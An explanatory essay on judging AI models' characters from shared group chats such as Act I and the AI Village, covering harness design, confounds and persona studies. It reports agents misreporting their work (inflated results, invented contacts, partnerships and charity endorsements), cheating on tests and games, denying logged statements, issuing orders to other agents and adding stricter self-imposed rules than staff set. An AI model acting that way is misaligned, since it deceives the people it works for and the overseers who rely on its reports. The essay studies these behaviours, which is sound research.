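# Comparing the characters of AI models in shared group chats

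## How a group chat with several AI models works, and what observers infer from it

A mixed chat is a single conversation between two or more different AI language models, with or without humans. The models are programs that produce text in reply to text. They include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, and "open" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most people talk to one model at a time, in private. Since at least 2024, a loose community of researchers and enthusiasts has also put several models into one chat room, watched them talk to people and to each other, and published excerpts. Readers often treat the excerpts as side-by-side comparisons, for example when one model seems warm and another evasive, because the models were apparently in the same room, answering the same people.

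These readers compare the models' characters, meaning each model's recurring tendencies in tone, conduct and expressed values, as judged from what it writes. The term doesn't imply feelings or an inner life. One rude message isn't enough to show that a model has a rude character, just as it wouldn't be for a person. Whether a group chat can reveal character depends partly on how such chats work and partly on what an observer has to assume to infer a model's character from the transcript.

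### Act I

A much-discussed example is Act I, which the pseudonymous developer ampdot ran in 2024 on the chat platform Discord. Its most active human member was janus, also pseudonymous, who wrote *Simulators*, an essay on how language models imitate characters. Another human member, Matthew Watkins, had written about "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make models misbehave. On the project's page at Manifund, a site where projects raise donations, ampdot estimated that there were 20 to 30 participants. Three or four people were active on a typical day, for hours at a time and in several threads at once. Newcomers needed an invitation and the approval of two moderators.

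The AI members included two Claude models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus), Gemini 1.5 Pro, and two models from the open Llama 3.1 405B family: Meta's "Instruct" version and Nous Research's Hermes 3. ampdot listed no GPT model among the members. Other members were fictional or historical characters, including Keltham, from the online novel *Project Lawful*, and the nineteenth-century French physicist François Arago. Most of the characters ran on a base model, which has been trained only to continue text and not to act as an assistant, so a developer can set it up to write as almost anybody. Act I reached Discord's limit of 50 bots per server with far fewer than 50 models, because several bots ran on one model with different prompts.

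Researchers and AI agents took part as "coequal members", in ampdot's phrase. Members could reply simultaneously, choose how they took turns, pick whom to talk to, and start or leave conversations. This is how Discord normally works for humans, but bots need additional software to take part. A language model produces nothing until software sends it text and requests a continuation, so when a bot speaks depends largely on the software's rules for making that request, which vary from system to system. Whom a bot addresses depends more on the model's own output, since the model can write another member's name, and that human or bot may then answer. According to ampdot, humans were always around and never left the AIs to talk among themselves unattended.

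In the comments on Act I's Manifund page, ampdot explained that the project grew out of work on a "pro-social AI entity", which ampdot wanted to grow up among other AIs instead of in a sterile environment. Act I was created as a social space, and the comparisons between models were a by-product.

In 2025 janus and Antra Tessera founded Anima Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI models individually and in groups and builds software for doing so. A separate project, the AI Village, gives several AI agents a shared goal, their own virtual computers and a group chat, and lets the public watch.

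### One turn, step by step

The harness is the software around the models. It builds the text that each model receives, selects which model speaks, and stores any memories. Most of Act I's bots ran on ampdot's harness, Chapter II. The documentation for *ChapterX*, a later Discord harness from Anima Labs, explains in detail how it does these tasks, though Chapter II may have differed in some ways.

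A turn begins when the harness selects a bot to speak, for instance because somebody has mentioned it by name. The harness then fetches recent messages from the channel, but not the whole history, because a model accepts a limited amount of text at once and providers charge by the amount. A sample configuration for ChapterX fetches only the latest 400 messages, and an operator can also set the first and last message by hand. In Act I, history did not carry over between channels, so a bot that had argued with someone in one channel had no record of the argument in another.

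Next, the harness labels each message with its speaker's name, because a model can't reliably tell from the text alone who wrote what.

AI companies built their chat models, and the interfaces other programs use to reach them, for conversations between two parties. Each message is labeled with a role, either "user" for the person or "assistant" for the model. To fit a room of eight into this format, the usual workaround puts the bot's own earlier messages in the assistant role and everybody else's in the user role, with names written into the text. When it is Claude's turn, a remark by Gemini therefore appears where a customer's request normally would. Anima Labs' *Connectome*, a description of related tools, objects that this discards information a model needs to reason correctly about who is who.

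ChapterX offers an alternative called prefill mode. The harness writes out the whole conversation as a script, starting each line with the speaker's name and a colon. The bot's earlier lines have the same format as everyone else's. The script ends with the bot's name and a colon, and the model continues from there.

The harness also places a system prompt before the conversation. These standing instructions may name the model and give it a role. The Connectome example for a three-way chat uses a single sentence to tell the model that it is Claude and is talking with Alice and Bob. Other operators write a full personality or leave the system prompt blank. The system prompt and the labelled history make up the context, which is all the text a model receives when it produces a reply.

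Finally, the harness sends the context to the model. In the ChapterX examples, a reply can be up to 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is, is set to 1.0. At that temperature, sending the same context twice will usually produce different replies. The harness posts the reply in the channel, where it becomes another message for the other bots' contexts. The model retains nothing between turns, so the harness builds a new context for the bot's next turn, and that context is the bot's only record of the conversation.

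In an invented example, Ana and Ben share a channel with a Claude bot and a Gemini bot. The channel holds five messages about a picnic, and the last asks both models for a decision. Both harnesses use the user-and-assistant format, but Claude's collects the latest five messages and Gemini's only the latest three.

| Message | Content | In Claude's context | In Gemini's context |
|---|---|---|---|
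| 1, from Ana | Rain is due at two on Saturday; should the picnic move? | User role, labelled "Ana" | Missing |
| 2, from Claude | Advice to book the village hall | Assistant role | Missing |
| 3, from Gemini | Advice to stay in the park and start at eleven | User role, labelled "Gemini" | Assistant role |
| 4, from Ben | He cannot arrive before one | User role, labelled "Ben" | User role, labelled "Ben" |
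| 5, from Ana | A request that both models settle it | User role, labelled "Ana" | User role, labelled "Ana" |

Claude recommends the hall. Gemini recommends the park and moves the start to one o'clock so that Ben can come, which leaves an hour before the rain. Gemini never received the forecast, but anyone reading the channel can see it there and will find Gemini's answer obliging and a bit careless.

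Giving both bots the same five-message window would remove that difference, but each model would still be continuing from a different position it had already taken. Claude would see message 2 as its own past advice and message 3 as somebody else's opinion, while Gemini would see the reverse. In script format, the two histories could match word for word, and the contexts would differ only in the system prompt and the name at the end. The contexts also depend on timing. If Claude's reply is posted before Gemini's harness collects its messages, Gemini's context includes that reply and loses the oldest message in its window.

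Real windows hold hundreds of messages, so in a busy channel older messages still drop out, but much later than in the picnic example. Some harnesses summarize older messages to reduce the loss. Connectome keeps a full log of the chat and compiles from it a separate working text for the model. One sample configuration keeps the latest 30,000 tokens unchanged and has the model condense older material, in chunks of about 3,000 tokens, into diary entries in its own words. Two models in the same long conversation would then work from different accounts of its earlier parts.

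None of this shows in the channel. A transcript, or a screenshot shared on social media, includes only the members' posts, not what each model received. ChapterX saves every request in full, so a researcher who runs it can look up the exact context for any reply. In 2024 ampdot was still raising money for infrastructure to log Act I's prompts and outputs, which were expected to take up 15 to 45 gigabytes a day.

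### The case for watching models in a crowd

In arguing for Act I, ampdot first criticizes the obvious alternative of putting the same questions to each model in private. Most evaluations, ampdot wrote on Manifund, give the researcher a special status, either by using a fixed set of questions or by having one person submit queries to one assistant. The results are "contrived and sanitized scenarios" that look little like the places where AI systems will end up working, which will contain many systems controlled by many different people, sometimes with no human operator present. If models will work in such places, a researcher who wants to predict their conduct should observe them there, preferably early, while the setting is still small and the people in it are friendly.

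This forecast has held up reasonably well. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich reports on the daily runs of the AI Village as an outside observer, much as an ethnographer might. Its agents, four at the start, coordinate through group chat, email and shared documents. A tester who only asked those agents questions one at a time would miss a good part of what they do.

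Act I cites an essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), for its general approach. Shlegeris compares researchers who study a model's internal workings to neuroscientists, and notes that neuroscience is only one way of finding out how people work. Psychologists learn a great deal from behaviour alone, and he argues that more people should study language models the same way. His argument supports private interviews with models as much as it supports observing them in groups. The case for groups also depends on ampdot's claim that models behave in ways in company that they don't in an interview.

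The fullest account of this comes from janus, the best-known observer of the material. In Act I, janus wrote, people chat about their lives, coordinate projects and fix software, and the AIs are simply part of it. This setting tests the models in ways closer to the complexity of the world in general. It reveals which of them have high emotional intelligence and which notice, or seem disturbed by, weirdness and nonsense. Some tend to break down into degenerate output. Some keep the manner of an AI assistant when nobody has asked for one, while others appear delighted to join in. A question set might miss this persistent assistant manner because it is appropriate when a person asks a question and waits for help, so a model that has no other manner looks the same as one that has several. Readers use the material to rank the models by character, but that was only part of janus's aim, which was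 mainly to study the ecosystem as a whole rather than the agents in isolation.

Other participants reported something similar. MB3 wrote on the project's Manifund fundraising page that members learn a lot about the models' personalities that "doesn't come through in the regular chats we have 1 on 1", but did not name any traits. Another supporter, Josh Whiton, thought the set-up made sense because AI will have to cope with "a raucous milieu" as well as with interviews. These are short comments from people who backed the project. Ivan Vendrov called this one of the most interesting lines of research, but found its state hard to follow and asked for fuller write-ups.

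Cube Flipper, a writer outside the circle, later published a more developed defence of the method in *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), an account of a long discussion with janus, Antra Tessera and a colleague. Cube Flipper studies human consciousness and sympathises with people whose evidence is impressionistic. The defence is that human psychology would look absurd if its practitioners could use only questionnaires and double-blind tests. In Cube Flipper's view, nobody would have noticed that Claude 3 Opus had an unusual personality, let alone asked why, without this kind of open-ended investigation. Cube Flipper also reports the standing complaint that the community is prone to confirmation bias, noticing whatever fits what its members already believe.

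The Opus example deserves some weight, because someone has to notice a trait before anyone can measure it, and a questionnaire covers only the traits its designer thought to ask about. But the claim that nobody else would have noticed is hard to check. The example is also weaker evidence for group chats in particular, because the credit goes to a whole style of work that includes long private conversations. Finally, the claim is about where hypotheses come from, whereas readers who use a mixed chat to say how Claude differs from Gemini are treating the transcript as a test.

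### From transcript to character

The test these readers have in mind is called a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control assign conditions to people or things as if at random. The textbook case is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies piped water down the same streets in the south of the city. One drew it from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, and the other had recently moved its intake upstream. Over the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 per 10,000 among the second's. He could attribute the difference to the water because which company served a house had little to do with how rich or clean its occupants were.

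If the cleaner water had gone mainly to wealthier streets, wealth would have been a confound. In a mixed chat, a confound is anything other than the models themselves that differs between them and could explain a difference in behaviour. Readers who treat a transcript as a comparison are in effect assuming, as Snow did with his streets, that everything is shared except the one thing under study.

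Suppose that over an evening in a mixed chat one model keeps offering itemised help while another trades jokes, and a reader concludes that the first is stiff and the second playful. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The models faced the same conditions.
2. They behaved differently.
3. The model caused the difference.
4. The difference would recur.

"The same conditions" here means that the models' contexts match in whatever affects the behaviour being compared, and that any remaining differences are effectively random and don't consistently favour one model. The contexts can't be identical, because each model in a real conversation has its own past messages. For stiffness and playfulness, the relevant conditions would include the instructions in the system prompts, how much of the evening's conversation each context contained, and whether people had been joking with both models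 or only one.

Saying that the two models behaved differently is sometimes plain observation, but it still needs a description of the behaviour that a second reader could apply to the same transcript with much the same result. "Offers help that nobody requested" meets this requirement better than "stiff". The observer also needs to consider the whole evening's chat, including the times when the playful model drew up a list and the stiff one made a joke. The length of the chat matters too, because a model that makes eight jokes in 20 messages is behaving rather differently from one that makes eight in 200.

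Saying that the model caused the difference implies that the second model, given the same context as the first, would have joked where the first offered a list. Observers usually support this claim by matching conditions, which rules out confounds. The claim also requires a settled definition of "the model". If a bot has instructions to play a melancholy physicist, its gloom comes from the model and the instructions together, and an observer who attributes it to the model alone needs some reason to think it would persist under different instructions.

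A difference between models is one of character only if it recurs. All the other premises can hold for a single evening without this one holding, because chance affects every reply. Suppose two models have exactly the same sense of humour, and each would answer a certain remark with a joke 30 per cent of the time. If each hears the remark once, one will joke and the other will not in 42 per cent of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The observer also has to choose where the difference should recur: on another evening, in other company, on other subjects, or in the models' next versions. One of the project's risks, according to ampdot, was that behaviour found in models at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, might not carry over to the next generation. The direct way to test for recurrence is to hold the conversation again. A run is one complete conversation, begun afresh, and a replicate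 is a further run under the same conditions, which shows how much the results vary by chance alone.

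## How observers describe Claude, GPT, Gemini and open models

Observers make three kinds of claim about models in mixed chats. Some claims are about style, such as long messages or a cheerful tone. Others are about conduct, such as whether a model finishes a task or reports results it never obtained. The third kind attributes a motive or a feeling, such as vanity or despair. Calling a model a liar combines a claim about conduct, that it said something false, with a claim about motive, that it meant to deceive. Most descriptions mix all three kinds, but a transcript supports some much better than others.

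### Act I's members in 2024

The descriptions from Act I are dated, since they cover models from 2024. On Manifund, ampdot describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in terms of its refusals, which other bots began to imitate. Sonnet also tried to moderate a debate between Llama 405B Instruct and a base model playing Claude Opus.

Bots running on Claude 3 Opus tended to identify with each other as one collective agent with a shared consciousness and intention, even though they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them that they ran on the same model. Llama 405B Instruct sometimes lapsed into strings of apparently random tokens and then returned to coherent writing, once after the François Arago character had called on Opus to help.

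ampdot gave these as examples and didn't count how often any of them happened. Anyone who reads the channel can see Llama's lapses. ampdot's further suggestion, that the junk might carry hidden content which other models could interpret, would need a test, such as asking several models separately to decode the same string.

### The AI Village

Most of the detailed descriptions come from the AI Village, run every weekday since April 2025 by AI Digest, an initiative of the charity Sage. Staff post a goal in the group chat, such as raising money for charity, then mostly leave the agents to pursue it for a week or more. Each agent has its own computer with internet access.

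*How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) explains that each agent's context includes its own memory notes, and that each reply is a single action, such as a click or a chat message, which the harness carries out before requesting the next. After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to note anything worth keeping, and when the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so an agent's record of its own past can go back more than a year.

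The original four agents worked two hours a day. The project hosted 19 models in 2025, and by late August 2026 it had 27 agents, each a different model. Viewers could post in the chat until the summer of 2025, and they can still read it, along with the agents' memories and much of their reasoning.

Shoshannah Tekofsky, who analyses the Village at Sage, wrote most of the descriptions, and a few outside enthusiasts have added their own. The agents also have profile pages with summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes most of the current summaries, so a Claude model is describing other Claude models as well as their competitors.

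### The portraits of 2025

*The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (Tekofsky, September 2025) described the Claudes as earnest workhorses. It called Claude 3.7 Sonnet slow, pleasant and always on task, and Claude Opus 4 a consistent top contributor that was also "its own number one hype man" and inflated its results twofold or more. There is evidence of both the diligence and the exaggeration. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the $2,000 that the agents collected for charity, and that Opus 4 won a contest to sell merchandise with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its rivals. Opus 4 also claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

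OpenAI's models differed more from one another. GPT-4o spent long stretches idle, while GPT-4.1 posted so much that staff had to pause it. The most notorious was o3, a model built to reason at length before answering. While the agents were organising an event, o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. The other agents believed it, and each spent more than eight hours searching for the list. o3 also made up a phone, a budget and some merchandise sales. For weeks it neglected its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, one of which reached 856 rows. Staff removed o3 after months of this behaviour.

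Observers' description of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most dramatic. It kept misclicking buttons, blamed the failures on broken software, and spent two weeks writing that it was trapped. It then published a plea for help, and a pep talk from the staff got it working again. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, 2026) also describes Gemini giving orders to other agents. During a project on global poverty, it appointed itself coordinator and sent them messages such as "Your goal is countermanded". It once led a week-long debugging session that documented 26 bugs. When the staff explained that the problems were mostly user error, it recorded in its memory that this invalidated its entire way of working.

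Grok 4, from xAI, had only just arrived in September 2025, and Tekofsky found it surprisingly bland.

### Which portraits survived

The Claudes' diligence has carried over to newer versions. In one chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. By 2026 the diligence often showed in how much they produced. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception. According to Kozobarich, it had a run of broken sessions in which it repeatedly promised progress and then stopped 80 minutes early.

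Self-praise is less consistent across Claude models. In late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them with invented claims about partnerships with charities or the popularity of a game. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes nearly the opposite habit in a model that joined in September 2026. Fable 5.1 publishes corrections to its own work, corrects those corrections, and has kept a ledger of about 110 checked claims, including its own mistakes.

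In late summer 2026, the AI Village team wrote that it had not caught the Claudes cheating so far. In the chess tournament, they were the only agents that refused to let the chess program Stockfish play for them. But floomf2653 mentions in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* that Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to repay a loan it had received on a prediction market. And in a game with secret saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so even after another agent produced the logs. That is weaker evidence, because the game called for concealment.

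The description of o3 mostly doesn't fit newer GPT models. GPT-5 still neglected its goals to work on spreadsheets, but as of February 2026, GPT-5.2 had neither done that nor made things up as o3 did. In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an early 2026 interview on the blog Thing of Things, Tekofsky said that GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 had less distinct personalities than their predecessors. The AI Village team does see cheating as a trait that has persisted, since o3 cheated on a personality test in 2025 and GPT-5.5 cheated at the word game Wordle in 2026. Unlike earlier models, the GPT-5.6 models write themselves rules about contacting people that are stricter than those in the staff's prompt.

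Gemini's despair and its dramatic explanations have changed differently over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still running. In 2026 it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary in its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that on 22 June the staff made helping it the goal for the whole Village. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026), the other agents talked it out of the theory in nine minutes, and the correction was still in its memory a week later. It kept misclicking, but now blamed bugs instead of an enemy. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, as of November 2026, describes it as still blaming its tools before checking, and retracting only when somebody shows it the logs.

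Later Geminis mostly lack the despair of earlier ones, but the taste for dramatic explanations lasted longer. Tekofsky found that Gemini 3 Pro kept going through setbacks without expressing distress, and AI Digest's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) portrays a model that works relentlessly and expresses gratitude. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini 3 Pro described routine chores as military operations. During the chess tournament, it decided that its computer was slow because a tired human was pressing the buttons, and it asked for a person to have a coffee. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a note to avoid some discussion threads because the agents in them were repeating themselves. When it condensed its memory, it turned the note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

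Gemini 2.5 Pro's suspicion has lasted in a single agent that rereads its own notes every session, so the notes may be sustaining it. Gemini 3 Pro started without those notes and produced similar stories, which is better evidence of a trait shared by Gemini models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was present and may have influenced it.

Observers have no shared description of open models, and the individual models have little in common. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images and works by typed commands. According to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* (2026), it built monitoring tools early on and then waited. The AI Village team calls it the bossiest agent and the one it has most often detected deceiving others. The figures on bossiness are mixed. In a group of 16 agents, DeepSeek gave one more instruction per hour than it received, the largest surplus in the group. Among 38 agents, its surplus was only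 0.2 per hour, compared with 0.3 for both Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined near the end of the 2026 fundraiser and was notable mainly for picking up the other agents' bad habits.

### Style: impressions against counts

In September 2025, three weeks after the first portraits, Tekofsky measured the chat itself in *The AI Village in Numbers*, which covers 12 agents over 24 weeks. Four agents had run for more than 200 hours, with a maximum of 286. The other eight had run for 50 hours or less, including o4-mini, which had run for only two.

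Tekofsky counted the agents' words and messages and scored their sentiment with VADER, a standard list of positive and negative words. All the agents scored as mostly neutral, and none had a negative score above 6 per cent.

| Model | Impression | Count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flattering | One of the two most positive, and the least negative |
| GPT-4.1 | Flooded the chat | Most words per message; chattiest apart from o4-mini |
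| Claude Opus 4 | Praised itself | Shortest sentences; not among the two most positive |
| Grok 4 | Wrote walls of text | Shortest messages; least positive and most negative |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Despaired | Barely more negative than o3, and less so than Claude Opus 4.1 |

The counts match observers' impressions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though Tekofsky attributes their chattiness mostly to response speed and the harness. The two only seem to conflict for Grok, because its long blocks of text were in its memory notes and the study measured the chat. The word list is too blunt a measure for Opus 4, because it gives "excellent work" the same score whether an agent is praising a colleague or itself, and whether or not the work was excellent.

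The impression that Gemini was despairing was right about July 2025 but a poor guide to its usual tone. Its negative sentiment peaked around 15 July, when the merchandise contest ended and at about the time of its plea for help. Such a short episode has little effect on an average over a long record. If an agent's language is normally 2 per cent negative and rises to 10 per cent for 20 hours out of 250, its overall score is about 2.6 per cent.

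The counts also showed traits that the September portraits had missed. Tekofsky judged GPT-5 the most formal because it wrote the longest sentences, used the least slang and never used a contraction. o3 had an unusually varied vocabulary, as measured by the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as an agent writes more, since common words recur. The ratios for 11 of the agents lay close to a single falling curve, while o3's was well above it. Tekofsky noticed that OpenAI models led on several measures but warned that this might be chance, with a probability of 12.5 per cent for three measures.

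Claims about style are the easiest to support from a transcript, because the transcript contains the writing itself, but a message count describes only one model in one setting. According to AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro has sent 21 messages an hour over its whole time in the chat. The profile pages also give rates for specific groups of agents, and there it sent 10.2 an hour in the group of 38 and 1.6 in the group of 16. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate in both groups, at 20.8 and 16.8, so its talkativeness looks more like a stable trait.

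### Conduct and motive

Conduct is harder to judge from a chat, because what an agent posts about its work may be wrong. During the poverty project, the charity Heifer International politely declined a web tool the agents had built to check people's eligibility for benefits. Tekofsky told Thing of Things that one agent summarised the reply as a review and a thank-you, and that agents later claimed in emails that the charity was using the tool. Kozobarich reports that by the end the agents were writing that Heifer used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Somebody who read only the chat would have thought the tool was a great success, but observers could correct the story because the Village also keeps the emails and action logs.

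Observers can misjudge a model because of its reputation, even when they have the logs. o3 once created a data file and forgot to name it. When the agents asked the staff for help finding the file, the staff couldn't find it either and, as Tekofsky admits, assumed it was another of o3's fabrications. Kozobarich later described what looks like the same episode as agents hallucinating a document.

The o3 case is the most useful for understanding motives, because Tekofsky investigated how the false statements arose. In a separate test village, Tekofsky asked models with fresh memories to open a Twitter account. The Claudes declined or got stuck, and GPT-5 kept trying. o3 replied that it couldn't, then supplied an invented handle and password. Tekofsky found the same sequence in the main Village's records, where o3 would generate placeholder data, lose track of having made it up, and then treat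 it as real. This suggests an error in record-keeping, though to an observer it looks the same as lying. Tekofsky still says that o3 "seems manipulative", but explains that this describes how it comes across to an outsider, not what it intends.

Gemini's despair and repeated complaints also have a plausible explanation in its records. Tekofsky describes how dozens of logged interface errors led Gemini to treat the next misclick as another one. The staff's correction was a single line against all those entries. Neither this explanation nor the chat can establish whether the model felt anything.

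The models' own answers to personality tests are not much help in describing their characters. When the Village's goal was to take such tests, the Claudes decided in advance what personality they had and answered to match, and the OpenAI models hurried through with neutral responses. Tekofsky told Thing of Things that only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through the questions by consulting its memory.

The best available evidence of a model's intent is its chain of thought, the text it produces while working out what to do. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of such text and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so. Yet most of the emails to charities and game sites contained invented claims. Either the agents made most of these claims without intending to deceive, or the intent didn't appear in the summaries.

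Kozobarich and Horwitz give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. During one contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro congratulated the leading agents in the chat, while its displayed reasoning called two of them "smug bastards". Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model was rewriting Gemini's reasoning in its own voice, so the insult may not have been Gemini's. It could also have been resentment that Gemini hid behind politeness.

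## Differences in prompts, names and software

If a smaller model did rewrite Gemini's reasoning before anyone read it, some of what looked like Gemini's temperament came from software. Prompts, names and software also affect a model's writing in less visible ways, and they often differ between bots in the same chat. A reader who doesn't know about these differences will attribute their effects to the model.

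### Several characters, one model

Some members of Act I, such as Gemini, were named after the model they ran on. Others had the names of fictional or historical characters, which didn't reveal the model. On Manifund, ampdot explained that the characters Keltham and January were running on Claude 3 Opus at the time, and that all the other characters ran on the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation between Keltham, January and François Arago therefore involved only two models.

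Keltham and January ran on the same model, so any lasting difference between them must have come from their prompts, their histories or the way people treated them. A difference between Keltham and Arago could have come from the model, the prompt or both, and a transcript isn't enough to tell which. An operator can also move a character to another model without renaming it, so screenshots from different months may show the same name on two different models. But the Opus bots kept identifying with each other under different names and prompts, which suggests that a prompt doesn't hide everything about a model.

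A role can change the impression a model makes even when the prompt doesn't describe a personality. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) generated 1,080 short dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese, with GPT-5.2 on both sides. They gave one side a role (chat partner, electronics salesperson or customer) and, in some conditions, also a personality trait or an emotional or rational style. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated that side's messages on the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality.

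With no trait or style in its prompt, GPT-5.2 came across as more conscientious when selling or shopping and more open when just chatting. The role accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in openness ratings, while an instruction to be highly open accounted for only 25 per cent. For neuroticism, by contrast, the instruction to be neurotic accounted for 93 per cent. Gemini rated the dialogues, and a second model's ratings agreed moderately to strongly with Gemini's, but no humans rated them.

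Suppose one operator's prompt describes Claude as a regular in the chat, while another's asks GPT to help members with their questions. Based on these results, readers would probably find Claude more open and GPT more conscientious, and might well find the reverse if the operators swapped prompts.

### How much is the prompt and how much the model?

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports figures in which the choice of model seems to explain very little of the variation. The researchers told seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, to be an adult with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. In a fourth condition, the models received no persona. Each model described a typical workday and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three models then rated the descriptions without seeing the persona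 instructions.

Across 3,473 conversations, the assigned persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 89.5 per cent in the outside ratings. The choice of model accounted for 0.3 and 2.6 per cent respectively, and the wording of the persona prompt for less than 1 per cent. Most of the remaining variance, roughly 7 per cent, was between runs under identical conditions.

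Each share is one source's variance divided by the total, so it shrinks when another source grows, and a small share for the model doesn't show that the models hardly differ. Suppose that differences between models contribute a variance of 4 and chance contributes another 4. If the assigned personas are far apart and contribute 92, the model's share is 4 per cent. If the personas are similar and contribute only 2, its share is 40 per cent, although the models behave exactly as before. The personas in this study were very far apart. On average, models scored themselves at 1.2 with the low-symptom persona and 29.0 with the high-symptom one.

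The condition without a persona better shows how much the models themselves differ. In that condition, DeepSeek V3.2 scored itself at 7.9 on average and Claude at 17.9. The means and standard deviations listed for it imply that differences between models account for roughly 54 per cent of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 63 per cent in the outside ratings.

Models given the same persona still behaved differently. With the moderate persona, the raters gave Claude an average of 10.0 and GPT 5.1 an average of 18.6. In a second experiment with 18-turn conversations, the high-symptom persona faded by 5.5 points in GPT 5.1 between turns 6 and 18 but by only 1.6 in Claude, so two bots that start a chat equally in character may differ by the end.

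ADHD symptoms are one narrow trait, and warmth or playfulness may behave differently. Still, the two sets of shares suggest that when operators write strongly contrasting personalities, as in Act I, much of the contrast readers notice probably comes from the operators' prompts. The models' own differences can show more clearly when the prompts are alike or assign no personality.

### What a name changes

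Even a prompt that assigns no personality often tells the model its name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested the effect of this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. A model's score is the proportion of words for which it favoured its real name, by writing that name after a pleasant word or the other name after an unpleasant one. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

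| GPT-4o's situation | Score against Gemini | Score against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| On the public website | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Through the developer interface, with no name given | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Through the developer interface, told it was ChatGPT | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Through the developer interface, told it was the rival | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

The website apparently puts a line naming the model before every conversation, while the developer interface, which group-chat software typically uses, leaves that to the operator. Without the line, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself. It answered "Claude 2.0" when asked which version of Claude it was. Mentioning the name alone doesn't explain the preference for GPT, because the line "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference.

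Lehr and colleagues found self-preference when models matched words to names, a task very different from conversation, but also when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology. So if one bot in a mixed chat praises itself and another doesn't, an observer should check whether both prompts named the model before calling the first one vain.

The name a model is given for its partner can also matter. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had GPT-4o play a 20-round game against Claude Sonnet 4. In each round, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. In some games, the researchers told each model only that its opponent was another AI agent, and in others they falsely told it that it was playing against itself.

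The false name lowered GPT-4o's average contribution by 2.3 points per round when both prompts asked for collective welfare, and raised it by 3.0 points when both asked for selfish play. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking for reasoning, the name changed GPT-4o's average contribution by less than one point under every combination of instructions.

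The software repeated the rules, and in a few dozen of the 18,000 rounds Claude Sonnet 4 commented on being reminded. In one game it complained about the "SEVENTH reminder", which an observer could easily take as a sign of an irritable temperament. The repetition prompted the complaint, but none of the other three models in the experiment reacted this way, so the reaction also depended on the model.

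Names affect how models judge one another's writing. According to *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's texts scored 60 per cent under their true label and 18 per cent when labelled as Gemini's. In a group chat with visible names, the same message may get a cooler response if it comes from a bot called Gemini.

### Playing to a reputation

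Well-known models also have reputations, and a named model can act to match its own. The company Opper runs a public site, the AI Roundtable, where a user puts one question to several models at once. Wunderlich explains in *About the AI Roundtable* that the models first answer independently and without a system prompt. In a debate, each model then receives all the first answers, labelled with the names of the models that wrote them, and answers again. This setup is more uniform than most group chats because every model gets the same material in the same format.

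In one session, the user named six models, called them the best ever, and asked them to roast each other, make assumptions and "read 'vibes'". Claude Opus 4.7 agreed that it was poetic, philosophical and inclined to over-apologise, but objected to being portrayed as a safety scold, calling this "2024 Claude erasure". GPT-5.4 accepted the role of the polished generalist who is a little too clean. Gemini 3.1 Pro boasted about Google's search index. Kimi K2.6 portrayed itself as the one that reads a two-million-token document to the end.

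Nobody had uploaded a long document or brought Claude a personal problem, so no behavior in the session could support most of these descriptions. Claude treats the safety-scold joke as old and recurring in its reply. A model can pick up such jokes from its training text or from the other models' first answers, whether or not the jokes are accurate.

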